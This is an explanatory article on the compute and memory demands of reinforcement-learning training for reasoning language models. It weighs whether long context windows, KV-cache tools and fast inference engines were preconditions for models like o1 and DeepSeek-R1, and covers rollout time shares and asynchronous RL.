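# Long context and fast inference as preconditions for training reasoning models with reinforcement learning

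## What reasoning RL asks of a GPU

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, in which it works through the problem, before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published its weights and a description of its training. In reasoning reinforcement learning (RL), engineers start with a pretrained language model (the base model), give it problems whose answers a program can check, and train it to make the attempts that ended in a right answer more likely.

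Little about the method of training reasoning models with RL was new in 2024. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls updating a model on whether its answer is correct almost the standard definition of RL. OpenAI released the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 2020, four years before its reasoning model o1. One possible cause of the delay is infrastructure. Between 2022 and 2024, engineers made running language models over long texts much more efficient, and reasoning models followed soon after.

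A tool of this kind may have been a precondition, meaning that nobody could have afforded to do the training without it, or it may only have made the training faster or cheaper. People easily confuse the two, since a tool that cuts costs by a factor of ten feels indispensable. Telling them apart depends on what a GPU, the type of chip that does most of this training, has to store and move at each stage.

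### One training iteration

Reasoning RL repeats one loop, thousands of times in a large run:

1. Draw a batch of problems from a training set.
2. Have the current model generate several complete responses to each problem. Each response is a rollout.
3. Check the answers. For mathematics, a short program extracts the final number and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs the model's function against unit tests. A right answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.
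4. Run the finished rollouts forward and backward through the model and change the weights, so that the better rollouts become more probable. This is the update step.
5. Copy the new weights to the GPUs that generate rollouts, and start again.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that each update used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 512. DeepSeek scored each rollout by subtracting the average reward for that problem's 16 rollouts and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right rollout scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the update pushes the model toward the right rollouts and away from the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every score is zero, and the group contributes no signal about correctness even though the GPUs have already generated it. A model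 that solves a given problem one time in a hundred will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time, so most of a weak base model's rollouts on hard problems are wasted.

Step 2 recurs because the training data are samples of the model's own behaviour. In ordinary supervised training the text is fixed, so engineers can reuse it. In RL, each update changes the probability of every token (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), so older rollouts don't include the mistakes the model has since started making or the approaches it has since learned. The update formula corrects for small differences by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. This correction becomes unreliable as the ratio moves away from 1.

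So rollouts don't have to come from the very latest weights, and DeepSeek took advantage of this. Its system generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512, and made a single pass over them, so the weights changed 16 times between rounds of generation. Other systems let generation and updating overlap and accept rollouts from slightly older weights. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap policy lag. Either way, recent versions of the model must keep generating almost all the tokens it learns from.

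When the stages do not overlap, the time for one iteration is the sum of the times for generating, checking, updating and copying. Generating differs most from the rest of a language model's training because of how attention works.

### Prompt processing and decoding

Language models of the GPT family are transformers: stacks of identical layers, each of which includes an attention operation. In attention, every token gets three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To process a token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes the average of the corresponding values under those weights. For token *i*, with vectors of length *d*:

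output *i* = Σ *j* softmax(*q i* · *k j* / √*d*) × *v j*, summed over every token *j* up to and including *i*

Each layer does this several times in parallel with different learned projections, the attention heads.

A model generates text one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache and reuses them. Without the cache, generating an 8,192-token rollout would mean running the model over 1 token, then 2, and so on up to 8,192, for a total of about 33.6 million token passes instead of about 8,000. Any serious estimate of the cost of reasoning RL, whether for 2020 or today, therefore assumes a KV cache.

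Generation therefore has two phases. In prompt processing, or prefill, the GPU already has every token of the problem, so it processes them in parallel and fills the cache in one pass. In decoding, it produces the response one token at a time, because each token is part of the input for the next. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) explain how the arithmetic differs in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced the vLLM inference engine. Prompt processing multiplies matrices by matrices, which GPUs do efficiently, whereas decoding a single sequence multiplies matrices by vectors, which leaves most of the chip idle.

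Reasoning RL is nearly all decoding. DeepSeek's mathematics problems averaged 122 tokens, while each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536. Techniques that speed up long prompts are a large part of the work on chatbots and document search, but they help little here.

### Why memory bandwidth sets the pace

A GPU is limited by how fast it can calculate and by its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can move numbers from its main memory to its arithmetic units. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) compares these two limits for decoding. To produce one token for one sequence, the GPU reads every weight once and does about two operations with each. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, that comes to about one operation per byte read. An H100, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU from 2022, must do about 295 operations per byte to use its full calculating power,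 so decoding one sequence uses well under 1% of it. On the older A100, the shortfall is also about two orders of magnitude, according to *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026).

The remedy is to decode many sequences at once. The GPU still reads the weights once per step, but each read now produces 8, 32 or 100 new tokens instead of one. A chatbot user might notice each reply slowing down a little, but in RL no user is waiting. The trainer has the whole batch of problems from the start, and all that matters is how soon enough rollouts are finished for the next update. Gholipour and colleagues list this among the main differences between generating rollouts and serving the public, and it makes very large batches attractive.

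The cache limits batch size in two ways. Each sequence has its own cache, so the GPU must store all of them and read them all at every step. How much these limits matter depends on the size of each cache.

### The size of the KV cache

For each token, every layer keeps one key vector and one value vector per KV head, which gives the factor of 2 in the formula:

cache per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

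Meta's Llama-2 7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, its cache takes 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes per token, or about 0.52 MB, so a rollout of 8,192 tokens needs about 4.3 GB. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives a matching 2.1 GB for 4,096 tokens, beside 13.4 GB for the weights. A larger model of the same design needs more. The same work gives 19.3 GB for GPT-3 at 4,096 tokens, which is twice the length GPT-3 could handle.

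Fifteen full-length rollouts of the 7-billion-parameter model, plus one copy of the weights, take up 78 GB and just fit on the 80 GB A100, which reads about 2 TB per second from memory. The table gives the maximum speed that this bandwidth allows when each rollout is halfway through its 8,192 tokens and has 2.1 GB of cache to read at every step. Real systems are slower.

| Rollouts decoded together | Data read per step | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each rollout |
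|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 GB | 129 | 129 |
| 4 | 22.0 GB | 364 | 91 |
| 15 | 45.6 GB | 658 | 44 |

Batching multiplies total output by five here but slows each rollout. A round of 8,192 rollouts of this length contains 67 million tokens. One such GPU would take about six days to generate them at the first rate and 28 hours at the last.

The gain flattens because the rollouts share only the weights, while each has its own cache. Even an unlimited batch could not exceed about 930 tokens per second at this length. With 15 rollouts running, cache reads overtake weight reads once each rollout passes about 1,700 tokens. *QuantSpec* (2025) reports that, for the same Llama-2 model, adding sequences cannot make long-context decoding limited by arithmetic, because the caches outgrow the memory of eight 80 GB GPUs first. Short sequences have smaller caches, and for that reason *What is your GPU waiting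 for?*, an explainer from the Belgian chip-research institute imec, classes large batches with short contexts as limited by arithmetic.

Designers can shrink the cache itself. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one KV head. Llama-3.1-8B has the same 32 layers as the example above but 8 KV heads instead of 32, so its cache is a quarter of the size. This is the 128 KiB per token that Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) use for their measurements in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*. DeepSeek's latent attention goes further by storing a compressed vector. Singh puts DeepSeek-V2's cache at about 0.07 MB per token, far below that of the much smaller Llama-2 7B. Paged attention reduces the memory that software reserves and leaves unused. It does not change how much cache a given sequence needs, as Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model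 internals, points out.

### Three limits on length

Arguments about whether long rollouts were feasible often run together three separate things, each of which gets harder as text gets longer.

During generation, the KV cache grows in proportion to the length of each rollout and the number of rollouts in progress. If it does not fit in memory, engineers can run fewer rollouts at once and accept lower throughput. Insufficient memory therefore raises the cost of generation but does not prevent it, at least until a single rollout no longer fits on the available GPUs.

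**Attention in the update step.** The rollout is finished by this point, so the GPU processes all its tokens in parallel, as it does a prompt, and needs no KV cache. It does need to keep intermediate results for the backward pass, which computes how to change each weight. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual implementation of the time, which stores a full table of attention scores in GPU memory, with a row and a column for every token. For 8,192 tokens at 2 bytes per entry, one table takes 134 MB. With 32 heads, a single layer needs 4.3 GB, as much as the same rollout's entire KV cache across all 32 layers. Doubling the length doubles the cache but quadruples the tables. FlashAttention computes the same result without writing the table to the GPU's main memory, so its extra memory grows in proportion to length, although the amount of calculation still grows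 with the square of the length.

Decoding a new token needs only one row of that square table, which takes kilobytes per head. So if FlashAttention made long rollouts possible, it did so mostly through the update step or pretraining on long texts, and had little effect on generation speed.

The **context window** is the largest number of tokens, prompt and output together, that a model can handle. It is a property of the model, so adding GPU memory does not extend it. A GPT-3-style model, for example, learns one vector for each of 2,048 positions and has none for position 2,049. This limit is easy to confuse with limits on GPU memory. Patel and Singh's table lists cache sizes at 128,000 tokens for several models that, as their footnote notes, cannot accept inputs that long. Lambert's remark that long-context models were a prerequisite for advanced reasoning concerns the context window. The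 window is indirectly linked to the previous limit, because the usual way to lengthen it is to train on longer sequences, which involves the same attention tables.

The GPU does not have to meet the first two memory demands at the same time. DeepSeek's system moved each model out of GPU memory when its phase ended, so the caches were gone before the update began. Adding the two together therefore overestimates the memory needed.

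### The tools and their dates

The KV cache was already standard practice in 2020, so it is not on the list. The tools in dispute are later ways of managing or shrinking the cache, a better way of computing attention, and longer context windows.

| Date | Tool | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Multi-query attention | All query heads share one KV head, which shrinks the cache |
| May 2022 | FlashAttention | Exact attention without the full score table in main memory |
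| July 2022 | Continuous batching, in the Orca engine | A waiting sequence takes the place of each finished one at once |
| May 2023 | Grouped-query attention | A compromise between one KV head and many |
| September 2023 | Paged attention, in vLLM | Small cache blocks, allocated as a sequence grows |
| November 2023 | 128,000-token window in OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo | Room for much longer prompts than GPT-3's 2,048-token window allowed, though OpenAI capped each output at 4,096 tokens |
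| May 2024 | Latent attention, in DeepSeek-V2 | Compressed keys and values |

A team in 2020 could already have used the method in the 2019 entry to train a model with a much smaller cache, so the arrival of the tools doesn't fully explain when reasoning models appeared. DeepSeek did generate R1's rollouts with vLLM, so the engine was useful to the team, but this doesn't show how much slower or more expensive the same run would have been without it.

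## Three answers to whether the infrastructure was necessary

Researchers have given three kinds of explanation for the four-year delay between GPT-3 and o1. On the precondition view, reasoning RL was too expensive for anyone until models had longer context windows and software could generate long texts efficiently. On the cost view, a laboratory could have done it earlier by accepting short chains of thought, a small model or a large bill. On the base-model view, the pretrained models of 2020 were too weak to learn to reason this way, even if rollouts had been cheap.

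The three views predict different results if a laboratory had received the complete o1 method in 2020, depending on what else it received.

| What the 2020 laboratory has | Precondition view | Cost view | Base-model view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method alone | Cannot afford to run it | Succeeds on a smaller scale or at a higher price | Runs it, but the model learns little |
| The method and the tools of 2023 | Succeeds | Succeeds more cheaply | The model still learns little |
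| The method and a 2024 base model | Still cannot afford it | Succeeds at a high price | Succeeds |

The last row is less clean than it looks, because a 2024 base model would bring a long context window with it.

### The case for a precondition

Lambert states this view most plainly, remarking in passing that long-context models "were a prerequisite to advanced reasoning behavior". His reason is that reasoning about harder problems can take thousands of tokens.

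Ross Taylor, who led reasoning work at Meta, came to a similar conclusion from his team's experiments. About two years before o1 and R1, the team applied RL to the chain of thought of Llama 2, which had a context window of roughly 4,000 tokens. The model's mathematics scores improved, but it showed none of the backtracking that reasoning models later became known for. In *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), a talk he gave with his co-founder Chengxi Taylor, he attributes the difference to "better base models, more RL computes, bigger context windows".

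Neither of them explains why the window should matter so much, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. RL can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the rollouts. To backtrack, a model has to make an attempt, notice that it failed and try again, all in one response. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, Brown says that his colleagues had long discussed ways of producing this behaviour, and that it appeared when they simply let the model think for longer as a baseline.

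If the window ends before the second attempt does, the rollout contains no final answer and the checker gives it 0. Any rollout that quickly reached a right answer scores higher, so training discourages the long attempts it was supposed to improve.

The other half of the case is that slow generation lengthens every failed experiment as well as the run that works. Brown says that much of the research in the years before o1 did not pan out. In a 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he points out that researchers can iterate easily when a model responds instantly and much less easily when it takes three hours. He was talking about future models that think for longer, but the point applies equally to older, slower software. If o1 took fifty large experiments, say, a laboratory whose experiments ran ten times slower would have managed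 five in the same time on the same hardware, and might well have given up. Fast inference can therefore be a precondition even if every individual run would be feasible without it.

Lambert's sentence and Taylor's list are about context windows and compute. The stronger claim, that nobody could have managed without FlashAttention or an engine like vLLM, depends on the argument from speed. The closest support is in Lambert's *Lecture 5*, whose slides list mature tooling among the reasons RL works now. But Lambert is discussing training stability there, and he credits the tooling with widespread adoption, which is a weaker claim than saying it made the first success possible.

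### The case for a cost multiplier

If cost was the only obstacle to training reasoning models with reinforcement learning earlier, there must be a reason no rich laboratory paid for it. Soon after OpenAI announced o1 and its successor o3, people who follow AI began asking why nobody had trained GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 this way in 2022 or early 2023 and built the result into GPT-4. By 2022 OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. Researchers had also found that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers. Rewarding step-by-step solutions that end in the right answer seems an obvious combination of the two. OpenAI may have been too busy to try it, but DeepMind had money and a habit of running many unusual projects at once.

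One person who asked the question this way guessed that the obvious approach didn't work and needed tricks that outsiders didn't know. A reply offered a more mundane explanation, that when a new training idea fails, researchers often can't tell whether the idea is bad or there is a subtle bug, and they can spend months finding out. Both explanations involve missing know-how, not GPUs.

DeepSeek's publication of its recipe has made the guess about contrivances look too strong. Lambert calls the approach "extremely simple", provided that the data are well chosen and the infrastructure is stable. But small details can still disrupt training. According to his slides, the Chinese company MiniMax found that computing a model's last layer at low precision made the inference engine's token probabilities differ from the training software's, which destabilised RL. Using higher precision for that layer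 corrected the mismatch. The problem arises because one program generates the rollouts and another learns from them, so it is partly a by-product of fast inference engines.

Brown's recollections suggest that researchers also neglected the idea. He told Latent Space that in late 2021 he expected a general reasoning method to take a long time, while Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought it might not be that hard. Many colleagues interested in RL hoped it would get more out of limited training data, and paid less attention to letting models think longer. One researcher left for a competitor after OpenAI had the method but before it announced o1, and later told Brown that the method hadn't seemed like a big deal.

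Even so, no prominent researcher seems to have defended the cost view outright by arguing that a laboratory could have built a reasoning model on 2020 infrastructure if it had spent enough money. Brown comes closest when he says that reasoning models "could have happened earlier", though he immediately adds that GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing. His remark that some reasoning models could have arrived 20 years sooner doesn't support the cost view, because he meant game-playing programs such as his poker program Pluribus. TechCrunch's *OpenAI research lead Noam Brown thinks certain AI ‘reasoning’ models could’ve arrived* (2025) includes a correction to that effect.

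John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who created the widely used RL algorithm PPO, thinks that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. If he is right, the main thing missing before ChatGPT was knowing what to build, and the same could be true of reasoning RL.

Without a holder, the argument has to stand on the three economies that a determined laboratory could have made.

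Lambert recounts that several groups rewarded language models for correct answers, on short chains of reasoning, well before o1. STaR, the "self-taught reasoner", trained a model on its own correct solutions and appeared in March 2022, two months before FlashAttention. TRICE followed in 2023, and in 2024 VinePPO used PPO with a right-or-wrong reward on two sets of mathematics problems. So the basic loop ran without the newer tools. But Lambert judges that these methods either did not scale as R1's did, or improved mathematics and coding while reducing the model's general ability. This record fits all three views, since each is compatible with small experiments running and producing modest gains.

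**Small models.** MiMo, which Xiaomi released in 2025, has 7 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth as many as GPT-3. According to Lambert's slides, it beat OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and code after RL. A laboratory in 2020 could have generated rollouts from a model that size with far less compute than GPT-3 required. However, Xiaomi pretrained MiMo on 25 trillion tokens, roughly 80 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Lambert concludes from MiMo that the share of mathematics and code in pretraining limits how far RL can go. MiMo therefore supports the base-model view more than the cost view.

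One answer is that without the infrastructure, training would simply have cost more. Lambert reports that the final RL run for Olmo 3.1 Think, an openly documented 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, took nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs. This is just under 150,000 GPU-hours, or about $300,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. A run ten times slower would have cost $3 million, which a large laboratory could easily have afforded. A run a hundred times slower would have cost $30 million, several times most estimates of what GPT-3 cost to train. This answer is therefore more convincing for a tenfold slowdown than for a hundredfold one.

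Compute budgets suggest that laboratories could have started training reasoning models sooner, but only on a much smaller scale than o1. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, the compute used for reasoning training grew about tenfold from o1 to o3 and was still below that of the largest training runs. This means o1's reasoning training used less than a tenth of the compute of a frontier run in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which would make the largest runs of 2022 about one sixty-fourth the size of those in 2025. A tenth of a 2025 run would therefore have been more compute than any laboratory used to train a whole model in 2022.

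Rollouts don't depend on one another, so ten times as many GPUs can generate about ten times as many rollouts in the same period. Using more GPUs for rollouts doesn't lengthen the model's context window. The cost view is therefore more plausible for inference engines than for context windows, although a laboratory could have paid to train a model with a longer window.

### The case that the base model was the limit

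Brown illustrated this view on Latent Space by saying that a pigeon that thinks about chess for a thousand years will not get better at it. He thinks that a pretrained model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps, and that this is why reasoning models emerged when they did. As evidence, he says that early attempts to get chains of thought out of very small models didn't really do anything, while larger models began to benefit. He adds that he hasn't measured the threshold.

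The podcast's hosts go further, hypothesizing that OpenAI could not have gone from GPT-3 to o1 without GPT-4 and GPT-4o in between. They call this hypothesis "unablated", meaning that nobody has tested it by removing those steps. Lambert also writes that several sources suggest RL for reasoning became viable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards.

Part of the mechanism is that a weak model wastes rollouts on problems where every attempt fails. With DeepSeek's 16 rollouts per problem, a base model that succeeds one time in ten gets both right and wrong answers, and so a signal, on 81% of its problems. That falls to 15% if it succeeds one time in a hundred, and to 1.6% at one in a thousand. In one of DeepSeek's 32-problem updates, an average of about 26, 5 and 0.5 problems would provide a signal at these three success rates. Once success is rare, a tenfold drop in the success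 rate means nearly ten times as many rollouts for each problem that provides a signal.

On this view, a weak base model multiplies the compute that training needs, and faster generation or easier problems could make up for some of the weakness. Lambert's slides describe how many laboratories now test problems in advance and keep those that the model solves between about 20% and 80% of the time. A laboratory in 2020 could have done the same with simpler problems. Brown's more basic objection is that if a small model's chain of thought does nothing for its answers, its correct rollouts contain no useful reasoning to reinforce, and generating more of them won't help.

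### How the views combine

The people who hold these positions mostly hold more than one. Ross Taylor's list includes base models, compute and context windows, and he singles out base models as "the thing that really got RL cooking". Lambert believes in both the long-context prerequisite and the capability floor. Brown thinks that reasoning models could have come sooner, but not on GPT-2. These views are compatible because training can have several preconditions, and it becomes possible only when the last of them is met.

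That makes retrospective testimony hard to use. In the two years or so between Taylor's attempt and R1, models improved, compute grew and context windows lengthened, so we can't tell from his experience which change made the difference.

OpenAI's timeline doesn't fit any of the three answers neatly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a context window of 8,192 tokens, and 32,768 in a larger version. It therefore had a far stronger base model than GPT-3, and room for long chains of thought, about 18 months before o1. Inference engines improved in between, as the precondition view would suggest, but a research team could also plausibly take 18 months to get a new training method working.

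Four questions separate the views better than the dates do:

- **How much speed did the tools give?** Reasoning RL on old software is a matter of budget if the combined gain was three- or fivefold. A hundredfold gain would put it out of reach for almost everyone. The answer depends on the length of the rollouts and on how much of the training time goes to generating them.
- **Are long chains needed?** If a model can learn to reason in one or two thousand tokens, GPT-3's window was large enough and most of the memory problems shrink. If the gains only appear at tens of thousands, Lambert's prerequisite looks right.
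- **Does newer infrastructure rescue older models?** Anyone can now take a base model from 2020 or 2022 and train it with current software. Success would count heavily against the base-model view. Failure would show that the tools were not enough, though they might still have been necessary.
- **Could the tools have come sooner?** A laboratory that lacked an efficient attention algorithm or a good scheduler for its rollouts might have written one, if all it needed was the idea. Researchers have examined whether inventing FlashAttention took large amounts of compute. If it did not, the tools may have been late mainly because nobody had yet needed them badly enough.

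## How much training time goes to generating rollouts

A faster inference engine shortens only the part of training spent generating rollouts. If that part is small, the tools of 2022 to 2024 can't have changed much by speeding up generation, but if it is nearly all of training, a laboratory with an engine ten times slower would have needed nearly ten times as long. Several teams have measured the share of training time spent on rollouts, with results from 49% to more than 95%.

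### What teams have measured

The highest figures are for mathematics and code. *History Rhymes* (He, Li et al., 2025) timed the training of 32-billion-parameter models with veRL, an open-source RL framework, under different caps on rollout length. *Seer* (Qin, He et al., 2026) timed three production workloads at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models.

Lower figures come from other kinds of tasks. Gholipour and colleagues timed the first 60 steps of training on requests from a deployed system, which call for shorter responses. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed agentic RL, in which a model acts in a software environment over many turns. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real code, using 32 H800 GPUs.

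| Measured by | Model and task | Length of rollouts | Share of step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32B, mathematics and code | Cap of 32K tokens or more | Over 95% |
| He and colleagues | 32B, mathematics | Cap of 16K | 91% |
| He and colleagues | 32B, code | Cap of 16K | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi-K2 | Mean of 38,959 | 87% |
| Qin and colleagues | Moonlight | Mean of 22,386 | 84% |
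| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B | Mean of 7,615 | 63% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production requests, longer chains of thought | Longer | 58% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production requests | Shorter | 49% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, software tasks | 30 to 50 turns | 54% |

Qin and colleagues summarise their three results as about 80%. Other papers give a single figure with less detail. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at up to 70% for rollouts of 16,000 tokens. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of typically over 90% from the developers of another framework. Most of these teams were presenting a system that speeds up rollouts, so they had a reason to study workloads where generation is slow.

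Rollout length explains much of the spread. Within each team's results, the share of time spent on generation rises as rollouts get longer. Longer rollouts also give the update step more tokens to process, but generation time grows faster because the KV caches grow too. Qin and colleagues describe caches that start at a few hundred megabytes and grow to tens of gigabytes. When memory runs out, the engine evicts some unfinished rollouts and later has to recompute their caches.

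Rollouts also get longer as training goes on. In one run by He and colleagues, the mean response grew from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 over 320 steps. A measurement of the first 60 steps, such as the one by Gholipour and colleagues, may therefore understate the share of training time spent generating rollouts over the whole run.

The share of time spent generating rollouts also depends on the other work in a step. In Gao and colleagues' bug-fixing task, the average step took 366 seconds, of which the update took 23% and setting up the software environments another 15%. Checking a mathematics answer with a program takes almost no time by comparison. For models trained like o1 and R1, on mathematics and code with long chains of thought, the most relevant figures are between about 80% and 95%.

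### When generation and updating have separate GPUs

In all the measurements in the table, generation and updating take turns. Many laboratories now run them at the same time on separate GPUs, which makes GPU-hours a better measure than step time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that generating rollouts for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think took 68,500 GPU-hours and the update step took 27,400. Generation therefore used 71% of the combined GPU-hours.

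However, the GPUs assigned to the update step spent about 75% of their time idle, waiting for rollouts. Excluding this idle time, the update step used about 6,900 GPU-hours and generation's share rises to 91%, close to what He and colleagues found for mathematics. Generation also used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to this model. According to Lambert's slides, inference for Olmo 3 took 5 to 14 times as much compute as training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the ratio in GPU-hours is 2.5 with the idle time included and 10 without it.

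Larger systems have a similar imbalance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes RL jobs with up to 8,576 GPUs for inference and up to 1,920 for updating, or about 4.5 to 1.

### What a slower engine would do to each step

Suppose rollouts take a fraction *f* of a step, and generation becomes *s* times slower while everything else stays the same. The new step then takes

(1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*

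times as long as the old one. If rollouts take 90% of the step and generation becomes ten times slower, the step takes 0.1 + 9 = 9.1 times as long. If they take 50%, it takes 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 times as long.

| Rollouts' share of the step | Generation 3 times slower | 10 times slower | 100 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.5 | 51 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 8.2 | 80 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 9.1 | 90 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 9.6 | 95 |

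Whether fast inference was a precondition depends mostly on how much slower the old tools were, and only a little on which team's share is right. Raising the share from 50% to 95% less than doubles the result in every column, while going from a threefold to a hundredfold slowdown multiplies it by 25 or more.

The formula assumes that the rest of the step runs at its current speed, though older GPUs and attention code would have slowed the update too. It also assumes the same number and length of rollouts, though a team with a slow engine would probably have generated fewer and shorter ones. Finally, it assumes that generation and updating take turns on a fixed set of GPUs.

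If generation and updating run on separate GPUs, a team could instead keep the schedule and add more GPUs for generation. If generation for Olmo 3 had been ten times slower, it would have needed 685,000 GPU-hours. With the same 27,400 GPU-hours for updating, the total would have been 7.4 times the original.

A team with a fixed budget would have to stop earlier. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) provides an example. The team released a 32-billion-parameter model after 750 RL steps, then continued to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. It stopped there because of limited compute, although performance was still improving. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model scored 70.7% before RL, 72.5% after 750 steps and 78.1% after 2,300. If each step had taken three times as long, the same budget would have produced roughly the 750-step model, which is weaker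 but still a reasoning model. On the table's 90% row, generation would have to be a little over three times slower to have this effect.

### Waiting for the longest rollout

Rollout time, as teams count it, includes some waiting. In synchronous RL, the update starts only when every rollout in the batch is finished, so GPUs that finish early sit idle. Separately, a GPU can waste capacity within its own batch, depending on how the engine schedules sequences.

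Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *AReaL* to avoid leaving GPUs idle while the slowest rollout in a batch finishes. The conference slides for *AReaL* give an example in which most rollouts take ten minutes and one takes two hours. Every GPU that finishes in ten minutes is then idle for the other 110, or 92% of the generation phase.

Real batches are less extreme, but GPUs still sit idle for much of the rollout phase. He and colleagues found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the phase, and that GPUs in systems such as veRL were idle more than 46% of the time. In one of Qin and colleagues' workloads, nearly half of the phase passed with only a few very long rollouts still running. In a batch of 512 rollouts, Zhang and colleagues found that 80% finished within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% could run to the limit.

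The wait for rollouts weakens the argument that a laboratory in 2020 could have just bought more GPUs. If the batch size stays the same, adding GPUs means each one decodes fewer sequences at a time. Fu and colleagues point out that memory bandwidth then limits decoding, so additional GPUs stop helping.

The generation phase also has a minimum length. At 50 tokens per second, a 32,768-token rollout takes 11 minutes, however many other GPUs are available. A run of 1,000 updates, each waiting for one such rollout, would spend at least 7.6 days on generation. If each rollout were ten times slower, this would rise to 76 days. Qin and colleagues report that splitting a single rollout across idle machines often speeds it up only slightly, and that the extra communication can even slow it down.

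The effect of slow rollout generation depends on its cause. Old GPUs with less memory bandwidth make each rollout slower, which raises the minimum training time. Software that runs few rollouts at once on each GPU lowers total output without slowing any single rollout, and a well-funded lab could make up for that with more hardware.

### Asynchronous RL

Teams have reduced the wait with asynchronous RL, in which generation continues while the model updates. The drawback is policy lag, meaning that some rollouts come from an older version of the model.

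The mildest version overlaps the two stages by one step, so that some GPUs generate the next batch while others learn from the last one. He and colleagues say this has been widely shown to preserve accuracy, although each batch still waits for its longest rollout. Zhou and colleagues go further with a system that starts 512 rollouts when it needs 256, stops when 256 are complete, and saves the unfinished ones to continue in the next step. About 40% of the tokens in a step therefore come from earlier versions of the model. Throughput rose by 8% to 44%, depending on the model, dataset and algorithm, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

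AReaL removes the shared wait. Three-quarters of the GPUs generate rollouts continuously, and the rest update the model whenever enough rollouts are ready. When new weights arrive, the generating GPUs pause, discard their KV caches, recompute them with the new weights and continue the same rollouts. A single rollout can therefore contain text from several versions of the model. To limit how far rollouts lag behind the current model, the system starts no new ones when the queue gets too far ahead of the updates.

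Fu and colleagues compared this with a synchronous version of the same system on the same number of GPUs. Training time fell from 41.0 hours to 14.8 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and from 51.1 hours to 31.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model on code. In both cases, the final scores were within half a point of each other.

They also tested how much lag training could tolerate. With the synchronous method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. With standard PPO, it scored 41.8% at a lag of one step and 40.0% at two, but only 23.3% at four. The scores at longer lags were noisy, with 35.7% at eight.

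The failure comes from a safeguard in PPO that limits how far an update can move the model from the version that generated the rollouts. When those rollouts are old, the safeguard pulls the model toward an outdated version. Fu and colleagues modified the formula to measure the distance from a recent version instead and to correct separately for the age of the rollouts. The model then scored 42.2% at a lag of four and 41.0% at eight, but still fell to 36.9% with no limit on the lag.

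Qin and colleagues write that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it converges better and is easier to reproduce. In asynchronous training, short rollouts are also overrepresented in the early batches because they finish first. Qin and colleagues raised the throughput of a synchronous system by 44% to 104% with better scheduling and a technique that drafts several tokens at a time and checks them together.

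Asynchronous training doesn't remove the bottleneck either. The Olmo 3 run was fully asynchronous, and its update GPUs were still idle three-quarters of the time. Morrison and colleagues found that adding generation GPUs did not completely solve this, because the update GPUs still had to wait for very long rollouts.

Asynchronous RL made training about 1.6 to 2.8 times faster in Fu and colleagues' experiments. It was not a precondition for training reasoning models, since DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating between generating rollouts and updating the model.

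### The idea before language models

A laboratory in 2020 could have taken this design from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), which DeepMind researchers published for training agents to play video games. *IMPALA* separates the actors, which play the game and record what happens, from the learner, which updates the model. Each actor fetches the latest weights, plays for a fixed number of steps and puts the record in a queue. The learner takes batches from the queue without waiting for any particular actor.

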